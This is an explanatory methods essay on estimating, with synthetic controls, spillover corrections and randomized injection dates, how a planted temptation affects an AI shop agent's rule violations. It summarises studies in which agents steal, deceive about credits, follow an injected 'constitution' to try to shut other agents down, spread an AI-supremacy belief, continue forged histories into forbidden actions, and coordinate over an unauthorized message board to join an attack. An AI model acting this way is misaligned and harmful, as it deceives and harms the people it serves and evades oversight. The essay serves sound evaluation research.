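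The analyst can leave out each remaining donor in turn and repeat the calculation. In the West German study, every such estimate stayed negative and close to the original. The three-donor shop example fails this check because removing either A or B leaves a pair that no longer matches the baseline. A real study needs enough donors to match the baseline without any one of them.

The donors can also replace the single neutral run. If every donor receives the neutral message about the supplier's warehouse on the day the treated shop receives the tempting one, subtracting the donors also removes the effect of the interruption. With ten similar donors, this is much more precise than using a single neutral run, because the donors' noise largely averages out.

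### Could different worlds serve as donors for one another?

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing the data that a synthetic control needs. The platform simulates a small town in which AI agents talk, trade, vote on laws and keep long-term memories. Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. All five had the same roles, rules, starting resources, tools, weather and news. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, among other things, but the agents had tools for all three.

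| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes over time | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Steady, almost linear rise | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rapid rise until all the agents died, within four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Close to none | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Rapid rise, then a plateau | 12 |

Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. Agents died when they ran out of energy or when the others voted to remove them. The deceptions were mostly false claims of having no credits left, which the researchers checked against the ledger. (The Claude figure leaves out 11 deceptions that the agents had declared to be experiments.)

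The worlds' crime records diverged within the first week. Akkil and colleagues also report that small differences on the first day grew into qualitatively different behavior by the second week. All the worlds began in the same state, so identical starts do not make runs comparable when the models differ.

Agents also behaved differently in the mixed world. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that broke the rules against violence, theft and arson.

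| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues attribute the differences to the influence of the surrounding population. But the tenfold fall for Grok comes from one run of each world, with only three Grok agents in the mixed one, and the rise for Claude consists of three violations, all by the same agent. Agents with the same model in the same world can also have very different records. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 216 of that world's 237 violations, and the third committed 3, though their different roles may explain some of that gap.

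These five worlds would make poor donors for one another. Suppose an experimenter had planted a temptation in the Gemini world on day 8. The Grok world had no living agents by then, and the Claude world had no crimes. A synthetic control based largely on the mixed world might have matched the early rise in crime. But crime in the mixed world leveled off while it continued in the Gemini world, so the analyst would have mistaken Gemini's ordinary behavior for an effect of the temptation.

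If the experimenter had tempted the Claude world instead, the GPT-5-mini world would have matched its crime record almost perfectly, but the two had little else in common. The Claude world was a stable society that cast 332 votes, while in the GPT-5-mini world nobody voted and everyone died. Their deception counts, 18 and zero, were at opposite ends of the range. A donor's main function is to respond to later events, which a dead population cannot do.

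A weighted average of the single-model worlds' violation rates overestimates the mixed world's rate by a factor of two, even with no injected temptation. The mixed world seems the most promising case for this method because it contains the same four models as the other worlds. It had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. Weighting the single-model worlds' rates in these proportions predicts a rate of about 3.1 percent, but applying the same weights to the models' actual rates in the mixed world gives 1.5 percent. The prediction fails because the agents' behavior depends on which other agents are present.

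Repeated runs of the same world would be much better donors. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found that the overall pattern was consistent but the numbers varied. However, they show one representative run of each world and released logs only for those runs. An analyst can't tell whether two Gemini worlds typically differ by 5 percent or by half, and so can't tell whether a simple average would be enough.

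The platform could support a suitable experiment because it can already stage events such as phishing attacks, and the experimenter can turn off the live news and weather to keep conditions identical. A dozen Gemini worlds could start together, and one, chosen at random, would receive the temptation on day 8. The whole world would be the treated unit, because its agents influence one another. Seven days of baseline are too few to fit weights to eleven donors, so the analyst would either compare the treated world's change in daily crimes with the simple average change in the other eleven or run the worlds for longer. Akkil and colleagues describe their 15 days as real time in one place and simulated time in another. If simulated time passed at different speeds across worlds, a model update could reach two worlds on different days of their runs.

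## Using sub-agents as the comparison

Suppose the shop's owner replaces the single agent with a team. Six buyers each order stock for one product line, a bookkeeper pays the invoices, another agent answers customers, and a coordinator hands out orders and divides the budget. Each is a sub-agent with its own context and log. The supplier's message now reaches only the toy buyer, between days 40 and 41, so the other five buyers are possible donors.

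Separate shops that run in parallel go through the same model updates, provider outages and news as the toy buyer. Its colleagues also go through events that happen only inside this shop, such as a new instruction from the owner or a failure of the approval system. Suppose the owner tells the whole team on day 41 never to run out of stock, and every buyer's violation rate rises by 0.8 per 100 actions. A synthetic control made of other shops would miss this, and the analyst would add 0.8 to the effect of the message. With the other buyers as donors, the 0.8 drops out. (Context compaction remains a problem, as it is with separate shops.)

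The disadvantage is that the message may change the donors' behavior too. Let $\tau$ be the true effect on the toy buyer, $w_j$ the weight of donor $j$, and $\gamma_j$ the change that the injection causes in that donor's rate. By the bias formula that Cao and Dowd (2019) give in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, the estimate is on average

$$\hat\tau = \tau - \sum_j w_j \gamma_j.$$

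Suppose the true effect is 1.0, the kitchen buyer has a weight of 0.6 and the garden buyer 0.4. If the kitchen buyer picks up the toy buyer's habits and the kitchen buyer's rate rises by 0.5, the weighted average of the donors rises by 0.3 and the estimate is 0.7. If the weighted average instead falls by 0.3 because the coordinator moved work between buyers, the estimate is 1.3. Spillover to a buyer with zero weight doesn't bias the estimate.

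A temptation that spreads easily therefore looks weaker than it is. If every donor copies half of the toy buyer's change, the analyst finds half the effect, and if they copy all of it, the analyst finds none. Cao and Dowd also warn that the method may give contaminated donors more weight. Two buyers that read the same notes will tend to behave alike during the baseline, so each gets a large weight in the other's synthetic control, and the message's influence can later spread between them through those notes.

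### How an injection reaches the other agents

| Route | What might happen after day 40 | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The toy buyer tells the kitchen buyer about the credit account, and the kitchen buyer uses it too | Too low |
| Shared memory and files | The toy buyer writes in the team's notes that supplier credit needs no approval, and the others load the notes the next morning | Too low |
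| Coordinator | The toy buyer spends a day on the supplier's statements, so the coordinator sends its routine orders to the others | Too high |
| Shared budget | The toy buyer pays with the supplier's credit and leaves more cash for the others, which then exceed their limits less often | Too high |
| Imitation | The others see unapproved orders go through in the purchase log without an objection | Too low |

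The coordinator can change a donor's violation rate without changing its conduct. Suppose a buyer commits 3 violations in 100 actions a day and then receives 11 extra routine actions a day. It still commits 3 violations, but its rate falls from 3 to 2.7 per 100 actions. This is another reason to report violations and actions as separate series.

Any of these errors can change direction, so the analyst can't assume that spillover always hides part of the effect. The toy buyer might warn its colleagues about the message, which would make them more careful. The coordinator might pass on large orders that need approval instead of routine ones. If the toy buyer spends the shared cash instead of the supplier's credit, the others may run short and start to cut corners.

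### Documented cases

The best-documented examples come from *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). In February 2026 they ran six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and the other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

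In one case, a researcher separately asked two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Although nobody had asked the agents to discuss the requests, Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the request looked like social engineering. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher. If an experimenter had tempted only Doug and used Mira as a donor, a warning like this would have lowered Mira's violation rate and inflated the estimated effect.

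In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server in a shared file, then edited the file to add special days with their own rules. Ash followed these rules, and on one such day tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the file to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. This shows that Jarvis was exposed to the file, but not that its behavior changed.

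Agents can also influence each other for days. After a researcher told Ash and a fifth agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages, they kept doing so for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and designed a coordination protocol that the researcher had not requested.

These cases show that agents change each other's behavior, but not how often or by how much. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and people intervened throughout.

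### Controlled measurements

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured how ideas spread through a team of six coding agents. One agent was instructed to promote an idea and could only send private messages. Each agent ran for 30 turns, and another agent counted as converted only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass it on.

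An automated search had selected the instructions because they spread well, so an ordinary message from a supplier would probably spread less. Still, the difference between harmful and harmless ideas matters for the neutral injection. If the toy buyer's colleagues ignore talk of an exposed account but pass on news of a warehouse move, the spillovers differ, and subtracting one result from the other does not cancel them out.

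Papadopoulos and colleagues also sent ideas along chains of up to ten agents. Some ideas kept spreading while their content changed. For example, a message about agents' dependence on American technology turned into one about dependence on Linux servers. An analyst who searches the donors' logs for "credit account" could therefore miss a looser norm that reached the donors in other words, such as a belief that small overruns don't matter.

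Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested what happens when an agent inherits another's misconduct. They used a modified Qwen model to write partial work histories leading toward a forbidden action, presented these to other agents as the agents' own earlier work, and told them to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model configurations, agents took forbidden actions in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 percent of tasks with an inherited history. The second rate was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than the rate when the researchers requested the same harmful action directly. An agent that only reads a colleague's log may be less susceptible, but the result shows that a donor that behaved well at baseline may still misbehave later.

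Influence may also depend on which agent receives the temptation. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how preferences in evaluating answers pass between three agents. All six directional coefficients were positive, ranging from 0.143 to 0.304. The average was 0.241 for the most influential agent and 0.154 for the least. The study used only two random seeds and did not measure misconduct, so these numbers can't be used as estimates of $\gamma_j$ in the bias formula.

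### Donors with no channel to the tempted agent

The most direct remedy is to close the routes before the run starts, because cutting the channels on day 40 would itself be a coincident event. The owner could give the garden and kitchen buyers their own notes, a fixed budget and a fixed share of the orders, and block messages between them and the rest of the team. They would still receive the owner's instructions and be affected by the same outages.

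The experimenter also has to test the separation. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agent evaluations, including mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Its default settings put each run in a separate container, a walled-off software environment, but connected the containers to the same network. They placed three new text markers in one container and read all three from another. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the transfer. Harbor, another evaluation system, gave each session its own network, and the same kind of read failed. No language model took part in these tests, so they don't show whether an agent would have found the channel.

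Agents have found such channels elsewhere. Wu and colleagues recount an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood into OpenAI agents that were assigned separate tasks but communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A warning could reduce spillover without cutting channels. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. But if only the donors receive the warning, they no longer resemble the toy buyer. If every buyer receives it on day 1, the comparison is fair, but the experiment then measures how a temptation affects agents that have been told to be wary.

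### Delayed disclosure

When the buyers have to work together, the experimenter can delay communication between them. Suppose the shop holds every message and shared note between buyers for five days, throughout the run. Anything the toy buyer writes about the account on day 41 reaches the others on day 46, so days 41 to 45 give a clean comparison. This assumes that the team can work with the delay and that the toy buyer can't affect the others sooner in some other way. For example, the coordinator must not reassign work during those days.

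The drawback is a shorter comparison. With independent daily noise of 1.0 and two equally weighted donors, shortening the comparison from twenty days to five raises the standard error from 0.27 to 0.55, and the smallest effect the analyst could reliably detect from about 0.8 to 1.5. The analyst would also miss a response that takes more than five days to build up.

### Dropping exposed donors

An analyst who does not know which donors were exposed can look for unexpected changes in their behavior. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, use baseline data to learn how each donor's value depends on all the donors' values in the previous period. They forecast each donor's first value after the intervention and drop the donor if the actual value falls outside a prediction interval, such as an 80 percent interval.

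This test assumes that no shared influence shifted at the same time. If the owner's new instruction raises all the buyers' rates on day 41, the test may reject all of them, even though the analyst wanted them as donors because they respond to such changes together. The test can also reject unaffected donors by chance. With an 80 percent interval and five unaffected, independent donors, the probability of rejecting at least one is 67 percent.

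Small spillovers are hard to detect. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee suggest averaging over longer periods when donors are noisy or spillover arrives late, though this gives other events more time to affect the result. Even with a perfect forecast and a 20-day average, the test would detect a change of 0.3 in one buyer only about half the time, so passing it is weak evidence that a donor is free of spillover.

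Dropping a donor can also make the match much worse. *The inclusive synthetic control method* (Di Stefano and Mellace, 2024) reanalyzes the study of German reunification, in which Austria made up 42 percent of synthetic West Germany. Reunification may have affected Austria too, which is a reason to drop it, but doing so raises the typical baseline error in income per head from 119 to 261 dollars. Without Austria, the estimated loss to West Germany is also about 42 percent larger, on average, than in the paper's own analysis, which keeps Austria and corrects for spillover.

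### Correcting for spillover

The inclusive method treats the spillover as a second unknown. The analyst builds a synthetic control for the toy buyer and another for the exposed kitchen buyer, each with the other in its donor pool. Suppose the kitchen buyer has a weight of 0.6 in the toy buyer's synthetic control, and the toy buyer has a weight of 0.3 in the kitchen buyer's. If the true effects are 1.0 on the toy buyer and 0.5 on the kitchen buyer, the two uncorrected estimates are

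$$1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7, \qquad 0.5 - 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.2.$$

The analyst knows the weights and the two estimates, so there are two equations and two unknown effects. Solving them gives the effect on the toy buyer:

$$\frac{0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.82}{0.82} = 1.0.$$

The method assumes that the analyst knows which donors might be exposed, that both synthetic controls would have kept tracking their buyers, and that some donors are clean. It multiplies errors in the match by one over the denominator, a factor of 1.22 here. If both weights were 0.9, the factor would be 5.3 and the result would be close to useless. Di Stefano and Mellace also offer a simplified version that uses only clean donors in the kitchen buyer's synthetic control. This avoids the amplification but may match the kitchen buyer less closely.

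Cao and Dowd use information from every unit, including the clean donors' own synthetic controls. In their simulations the true effect was 5, and 13 of the 50 donors had a spillover of 3. The table shows the typical error of each method as the clean donors became less like the treated unit.

| Method | Clean donors match | Moderately different | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the exposed donors | 1.10 | 1.92 | 3.81 |
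| Inclusive method | 1.09 | 2.11 | 4.64 |
| Cao and Dowd's method | 1.18 | 1.46 | 1.48 |

Cao and Dowd's method does well with dissimilar donors because it can extrapolate beyond them. The simulated data followed the kind of linear model the method was designed for, but data from a team of agents may not.

The method needs at least one clean donor when the exposed donors may each react differently. If all the donors shift by the same amount, the analyst can estimate only the difference between the toy buyer and the rest. This could easily happen in a team whose members all load the same notes every morning. Cao and Dowd provide a test of whether the analyst has listed the right exposed donors, but they caution that passing it does not prove the list correct, especially with few periods after the intervention.

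Both corrections also lose part of the benefit of using sub-agents as donors. When the analyst lets each exposed donor's spillover take any value, only the clean donors' later outcomes can enter the counterfactual. If the owner's instruction raises all the buyers' rates by 0.8 and the only clean donors are in other shops, the corrected estimate includes that 0.8 in the message's effect. The exposed buyers still improve the baseline match, but they no longer help remove the effects of events that happen only in their own shop.

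### Treating the whole team as the unit

If spillover reaches every buyer, the experimenter can measure the effect on the whole team instead. Suppose the toy buyer's rate rises by 1.0 and the other five buyers' rates rise by 0.3 each. The average across all six then rises by about 0.42. Averaging reduces independent daily noise from 1.0 to 0.41, so the team effect is about as easy to detect as the effect on the toy buyer alone. Without spillover, the average would rise by only 0.17, which would be much harder to detect.

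This approach measures a different effect, one that includes the spread of misconduct. That may be the more useful measure for an owner who wants to know what a temptation does to the shop. The approach also needs other teams as donors, with the same models and the same mix of roles. The two groups in *Agents of Chaos* could not have served as donors for each other because they used different models. The mixed population in *Emergence World* showed that changing an agent's companions can change its behavior. An analyst with only one team has to project that team's own baseline instead.

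### Different roles

Even without spillover, the other sub-agents can be a poor match because they do different jobs. Suppose the toy buyer's rate averages 2.5 in the first half of the baseline and 3.5 in the second, while the customer service agent's averages 0.4 in both halves and the bookkeeper's is zero. No weighted average of the other two agents' rates can exceed 0.4, so none can match the buyer's. Subtracting each agent's baseline average removes the difference in level, but not the difference in how the agents respond to events. For example, a holiday rush brings the buyer more large orders and the customer service agent more questions, but only the orders create opportunities to overspend.

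A shared job title doesn't make two agents comparable. Doug and Mira used the same model and had the same owner, yet one refused the file request that the other accepted. Doug also had a web browser and Mira did not, so they could not download research papers the same way. The experimenter should give the buyers the same tools and permissions, compare violations per spending decision instead of per action, and choose at random which buyer receives the message.

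### Choosing between nearby and isolated donors

The best donor is a buyer in the same shop with the same role and no channel to the toy buyer. If the team has none, the analyst has to choose between nearby donors, which may have reacted to the message, and isolated donors in other shops, which may have missed an event in the toy buyer's shop. Suppose the true effect is 1.0, the spillover to nearby buyers is 0.3, and an instruction from the owner adds 0.8 for every buyer in the shop. The nearby buyers then give an estimate of 0.7, and the other shops give 1.8. Without the instruction, the other shops would give the correct estimate of 1.0.

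Di Stefano and Mellace suggest comparing how well the synthetic control matches the baseline with and without the exposed donors. An experimenter could adapt their thresholds, which they admit are somewhat arbitrary, into a rule to write down before the injection:

1. Choose the weights from days 1 to 27, once with isolated donors only and once with the nearby donors included. Compare the prediction errors on days 28 to 40.
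2. If the isolated donors' error is less than 25 percent larger, use them alone.
3. If it is more than 50 percent larger, include the nearby donors and correct for spillover. Use the full inclusive method if the amplification factor is below 1.25. Otherwise use the simplified version, provided that clean donors match the exposed ones well.
4. Between those limits, prefer the isolated donors, because a poor match is visible before the injection and spillover is not.
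5. If the event log shows that something affected the whole shop near day 40, also report the uncorrected estimate from the nearby donors, with a range for spillover from trial runs of the same team.

With only 13 days of independent noise, each prediction error is uncertain by about 20 percent, so a gap of 25 percent can arise by chance. A longer baseline makes the rule more reliable.

To estimate the range in the last step, the experimenter can send the message to one buyer in several simulated copies of the team and measure how much the other buyers change. If the weighted donors changed by between −0.1 and 0.3 in those trials, an uncorrected estimate of 0.7 corresponds to a true effect between 0.6 and 1.0, before allowing for noise.

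## How much one run can prove

At 100 actions a day, the shop's log contains 6,000 actions by day 60, but the experimenter sent only one message. More actions make each day's violation rate more precise. They don't show how often the rate shifts by itself, or how another shop would have reacted.

Suppose the average over 20 days typically differs from the average over the previous 40 by 0.7 violations per 100 actions, for reasons that last for weeks, such as a note in the agent's memory. Independent daily noise of 1.0 adds a standard error of 0.27, which makes 0.75 in all. If the agent took ten times as many actions and the daily noise shrank accordingly, the total would fall only to 0.71. (The same reasoning lies behind the effective sample size.)

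An experimenter may want to make any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior changed at the injection | Many measurements before and after | Drift or noise resembles a change |
| The injection caused the change | A randomly drawn date or shop, and a clean event log | Something else happened at the same time |
| Other runs would respond similarly | Other runs | This agent was unusual |

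A single run can provide good evidence that behavior changed and some evidence about the cause, but almost none about other runs. Even if the analyst is certain that the message made one randomly chosen shop break more rules, the exact lower 95 percent confidence limit on the share of shops that would respond this way is only 5 percent. If three out of three shops respond, the limit rises to $0.05^{1/3}$, or 37 percent, and if ten out of ten respond, it rises to 74 percent. *Single-case experimental designs* (Tanious, Manolov and colleagues, 2024) recommends replication to assess how far a result generalizes.

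### Placebo tests on false dates

A placebo test repeats the analysis on a date or donor where nothing was injected. For the shop, the analyst might compare each stretch of 10 days with the 10 days before it. At the real injection, the fitted rate rises by about 1.7, from 3.8 on days 31 to 40 to 5.5 on days 41 to 50. The analyst can make the same comparison at 21 false dates in the baseline, from day 11 to day 31. Because the shop's rate drifts upward, the differences at these dates average about 0.5 instead of zero, with a typical scatter of 0.45. The real rise stands out, but only about 1.2 of it is beyond the average rise at the false dates.

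If the analysis finds "effects" at many false dates, as segmented regression did with Cho's handgun data, the analyst shouldn't trust it at the real one. Finding few or no false effects is less informative. Even if the shop's real date ranks first among the 22 dates, the p-value isn't 1/22, because the false dates share most of their data. Only two of them, days 11 and 31, use completely separate measurements. The experimenter may also have chosen the real date for a reason connected with the agent's behavior.

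### Placebo tests on donors

With a synthetic control, the analyst can pretend that each donor in turn received the message and build a synthetic control for it from the other shops. Some donors are hard to match and will have large gaps throughout, so the usual comparison divides each shop's later error by its baseline error:

$$R_j = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=41}^{60} \hat\tau_{jt}^2}{\frac{1}{40}\sum_{t=1}^{40} \hat\tau_{jt}^2}}.$$

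Here $\hat\tau_{jt}$ is the gap between shop $j$ and its synthetic control on day $t$. If the treated shop's typical gap grows from 0.5 to 1.5, its ratio is 3. A donor whose typical gap grows from 1.2 to 1.8 ends with a larger gap but has a ratio of only 1.5.

The p-value is the share of all shops, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated shop's. With 19 donors, the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the treated shop must have the largest ratio to reach it. With the three donors in the earlier example, the smallest possible value is 1/4, so no effect could be significant, however large.

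The ratio also ignores direction, so a shop that becomes much more careful can rank as high as one that becomes careless. It is unreliable when the weights fit the baseline almost perfectly by chance, because dividing by a tiny baseline error turns even a small later error into a large ratio. If a shop and its synthetic control both have a baseline of zeros, the ratio is undefined.

The meaning of the rank depends on how the experimenter chose the treated shop. If the experimenter picked it at random from the 20, it had a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first even if the message did nothing, so the p-value is exact. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, note that random assignment is often implausible when the units are states or countries, and that the test may then need a more qualitative interpretation.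 The same applies if the experimenter tempted the shop with the most erratic agent, which might have ranked first anyway. The rank then shows how unusual the shop's gap was among these donors, but it does not give the probability of a false alarm.

### Conformal tests

Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a test that compares different periods of the treated unit, not different units. It does not require random assignment or a good model of every donor. For the shop, it works as follows:

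1. Assume a particular effect for each day after the injection, such as zero, and subtract it from the observed rates. If the assumption is right, what remains is the rate without the message.
2. Fit the model of the untempted rate, such as a synthetic control, to all 60 days.
3. Calculate the residual $\hat u_t$ for each day and add up the later ones:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{20}} \sum_{t=41}^{60} |\hat u_t|.$$

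4. Shift the whole series of residuals by one day, moving the last residual to the front, and calculate $S$ again. Repeat this for all 60 positions. The p-value is the share of positions in which $S$ is at least as large as in the original order.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/60. Shifting the residuals as a block mostly preserves the resemblance between neighboring days. To get a confidence interval for the effect on one day, the analyst repeats the test with different assumed effects and keeps those the test does not reject.

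The usual approach estimates the counterfactual from the baseline alone. A model fitted this way follows some of the baseline's noise, so its errors there are too small and its later errors look unusual by comparison. Fitting the model to all 60 days reduces this problem. In a simulation with 19 baseline periods and 50 donors, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that fitting to the baseline alone produced error rates far from the intended 10 percent, while fitting to all the periods kept them close to it. The drawback is that a flexible model can absorb part of a real effect. For instance, a straight line fitted to all 60 days would tilt upward to fit part of a jump on day 41.

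The test is exact if every ordering of the residuals is equally likely. If the residuals are serially dependent, the test is approximately valid when the model estimates the untempted rate well and the random shocks behave the same way before and after the injection. The test therefore gives good evidence that behavior changed, but it can't distinguish the effect of the message from that of a model update on day 41, which would also enlarge the later residuals.

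### Drawing the injection date at random

The researcher can strengthen the causal claim by choosing the treatment's start point at random. *Randomized single-case AB phase designs* (Michiels and Onghena, 2018) traces this idea to Edgington, who proposed it in 1975 for experiments on one person. The researcher lists the possible start points, draws one, runs the experiment, and then calculates the same test statistic for every start point on the list. The p-value is the share of start points whose statistic is at least as large as that of the one drawn. With 10 measurements and at least three in each period, there are five possible start points, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.2.

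For the shop, the list might contain the 20 days from day 31 to day 50, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/20, or 0.05. If the message has no effect, the shop's violation rates would have been the same whichever day the experimenter drew. Since each day was equally likely to be drawn, the real date has at most a 5 percent chance of having the largest statistic, barring ties.

This argument requires no model of the baseline, so drift, serial dependence and sudden breaks cannot raise the false alarm rate. Michiels and Onghena confirmed this in simulations with unexpected linear trends. The analyst changes only the injection date, which was chosen at random, so the test does not require neighboring measurements to be interchangeable. Some statisticians object that serial dependence makes such tests invalid, which is true when an analyst shuffles measurements from a run whose injection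 date was not randomized.

An unrelated event, such as a context compaction, can still fall on the chosen day and make the real date rank first even if the message had no effect. The 5 percent error rate allows for such coincidences across many experiments, but in any one run the experimenter has to check the event log. Drawing the date at random also doesn't separate the effect of the temptation from the effect of receiving an unexpected message, so a neutral injection is still useful.

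Postponing the injection after drawing its date can also invalidate the test, because the date then depends on the agent's behavior. The experimenter should wait until the baseline is long and stable enough, then draw a date from the next 20 days and keep to it.

#### Why a single draw has little power

The real date has to beat all 19 others, and its neighbors use nearly the same data. Suppose the message causes a lasting jump of 1.5, the daily noise is 1.0, and the test statistic is the average of the following 10 days minus the average of the preceding 10. The probability that the real date has a larger statistic than the day after it is

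$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{6}}\right) \approx 0.73,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that it beats both neighbors is 0.73², or about 53 percent. The test therefore has less than a 53 percent chance of detecting an effect that a regression would usually find. Longer averages would not help, because the window length cancels out of the formula.

Spacing the eligible dates a week apart raises the true date's probability of beating one neighbor to 95 percent, but 20 such dates span 19 weeks. Michiels and Onghena conclude that the design has enough power only for large effects and long series. In *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB design*, Bouwmeester and Jongerling (2020) report that power for a single subject is close to zero unless the effect exceeds 1.5 standard deviations and there are more than 40 measurements.

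A regression has more power than a randomization test because it assumes more about the baseline. The experimenter can use the regression to estimate the size of the effect and the randomization test to check whether the result depends on those assumptions. If only the regression is significant, the causal claim depends on the baseline model.

### Several runs with staggered dates

If three shops each independently draw a date from 20 days, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible combinations. The analyst averages the test statistic over the three shops and ranks the real combination among the 8,000, so the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.05 to 0.000125. The shops must not influence one another, or one shop's results would depend on another's date.

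Independent draws can still put two injections on the same day, and one provider update could then affect both shops. To prevent this, the experimenter can give the shops separate ranges, such as days 31 to 36, 38 to 43 and 45 to 50, and randomize which shop gets which range. An event shared by all the shops can then coincide with at most one injection, and there are still $3! \times 6^3 = 1{,}296$ combinations, far more than the 20 needed for a p-value of 0.05. Bouwmeester and Jongerling studied this staggered design. Two subjects with three possible start points each give only 18 combinations, so the p-value can't get as low as 0.05.

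A test with many combinations can still have low power. The table shows how often the test detected an effect in simulations with six subjects, three possible start points each and 60 measurements. Effect sizes are in standard deviations of the daily measurements.

| Effect | Immediate | Builds up over the first quarter of the treated period | Builds up over the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97% | 40% | 15% |
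| 1.0, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring measurements | 80% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 12% | 7% |

Gradual effects are hard to detect because the test compares the real date with later ones. If the agent takes a week to start using the credit account, a false date a few days after the real one excludes the weak early days from the "after" period and produces a larger difference than the real date does. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* notes that the analyst can choose the test statistic. If trial runs suggest a slow response, the statistic could leave out the first week after each candidate date.

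The shop's average effect of 0.975 is about one standard deviation, so six shops would be a reasonable design if the response is immediate. The test's conclusion would still apply only to those six shops. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects* describes such a result as a tentative causal inference, not an inference about a population.

### Tempting the same agent again

Clinical and educational researchers often remove a treatment and then reintroduce it. If behavior changes each time, a coinciding event is unlikely to be the cause. Michiels and Onghena cite guidelines that accept only designs with at least two such cycles, but they defend introducing a treatment only once when it cannot be reversed.

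A temptation is usually hard to reverse. The supplier can close the credit account on day 51, but the agent may remember that it used the account without consequences, or may have written in its notes that small overruns need no approval. *Single case designs* quotes Mirza and colleagues, who wrote in a review that the repeated design suits treatments that "act and cease to act quickly." If the shop's violation rate returns to its old level after day 51, that would be evidence that the message had raised it. If the rate stays high, the message may have had a lasting effect or something unrelated may have raised the rate, and the high rate would not show which.

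Restoring the agent's memory from day 40 would remove its knowledge of the account, but it would also remove ten days of legitimate knowledge about orders and customers, which could change its behavior too.

An experimenter can still send several temptations to one agent if each is small. Suppose ten supplier messages arrive over 60 days, and the experimenter randomly makes five tempting and five neutral. The analyst compares violations in the two days after each kind of message. There are 252 ways to choose the five tempting messages, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. But if the first tempting message makes the agent careless for weeks, violations will also be high after the neutral messages, and the comparison will understate the effect. The agent will also have seen earlier temptations by the time it receives later ones, so the average does not describe its response to a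 first temptation.

### Randomizing at every decision

*Knowing When to Intervene*, by Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (November 2026), takes repeated randomization much further. At each eligible decision within an agent's task, the software records the history so far and flips a fair coin to decide whether to intervene or apply a control condition before the agent continues. Earlier interventions can change later behavior and the number of later decisions, but each coin flip is independent of everything before it.

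The study defines three effects on the final outcome of the task:

- the effect of intervening at one decision while later interventions remain random;
- the effect of intervening at one decision and never again;
- the effect of always intervening at a certain kind of decision, compared with never intervening at all.

For the effect with random later interventions, the researchers use augmented inverse probability weighting. Each decision gets a score

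$$\hat D = \hat m_1 - \hat m_0 + \frac{A}{e}(Y - \hat m_1) - \frac{1-A}{1-e}(Y - \hat m_0).$$

$Y$ is the final outcome, such as 1 for a rule violation and 0 otherwise. $A$ is 1 if the coin flip resulted in the intervention and 0 if not, and $e$ is the known probability that $A = 1$, here one half. The predictions $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ are the expected outcomes with and without the intervention, given the history. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.2, and $A = 1$. The score is then 1.5 if the task ends in a violation and −0.5 if it does not. Neither is a plausible effect for one decision, but the average over many decisions is right even if the predictions are poor, because the experimenter knows $e$ exactly, and better predictions only make that average less noisy.

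Estimating the other two effects requires a structural nested mean model, which describes how the effect of one intervention depends on features of the history, such as earlier errors. The software subtracts the estimated effects of later interventions from the final outcome. In the simplest case, it starts with the last stage of the task and works backward. These estimates are reliable only if the model includes the right features.

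#### Adversarial notes and test edits

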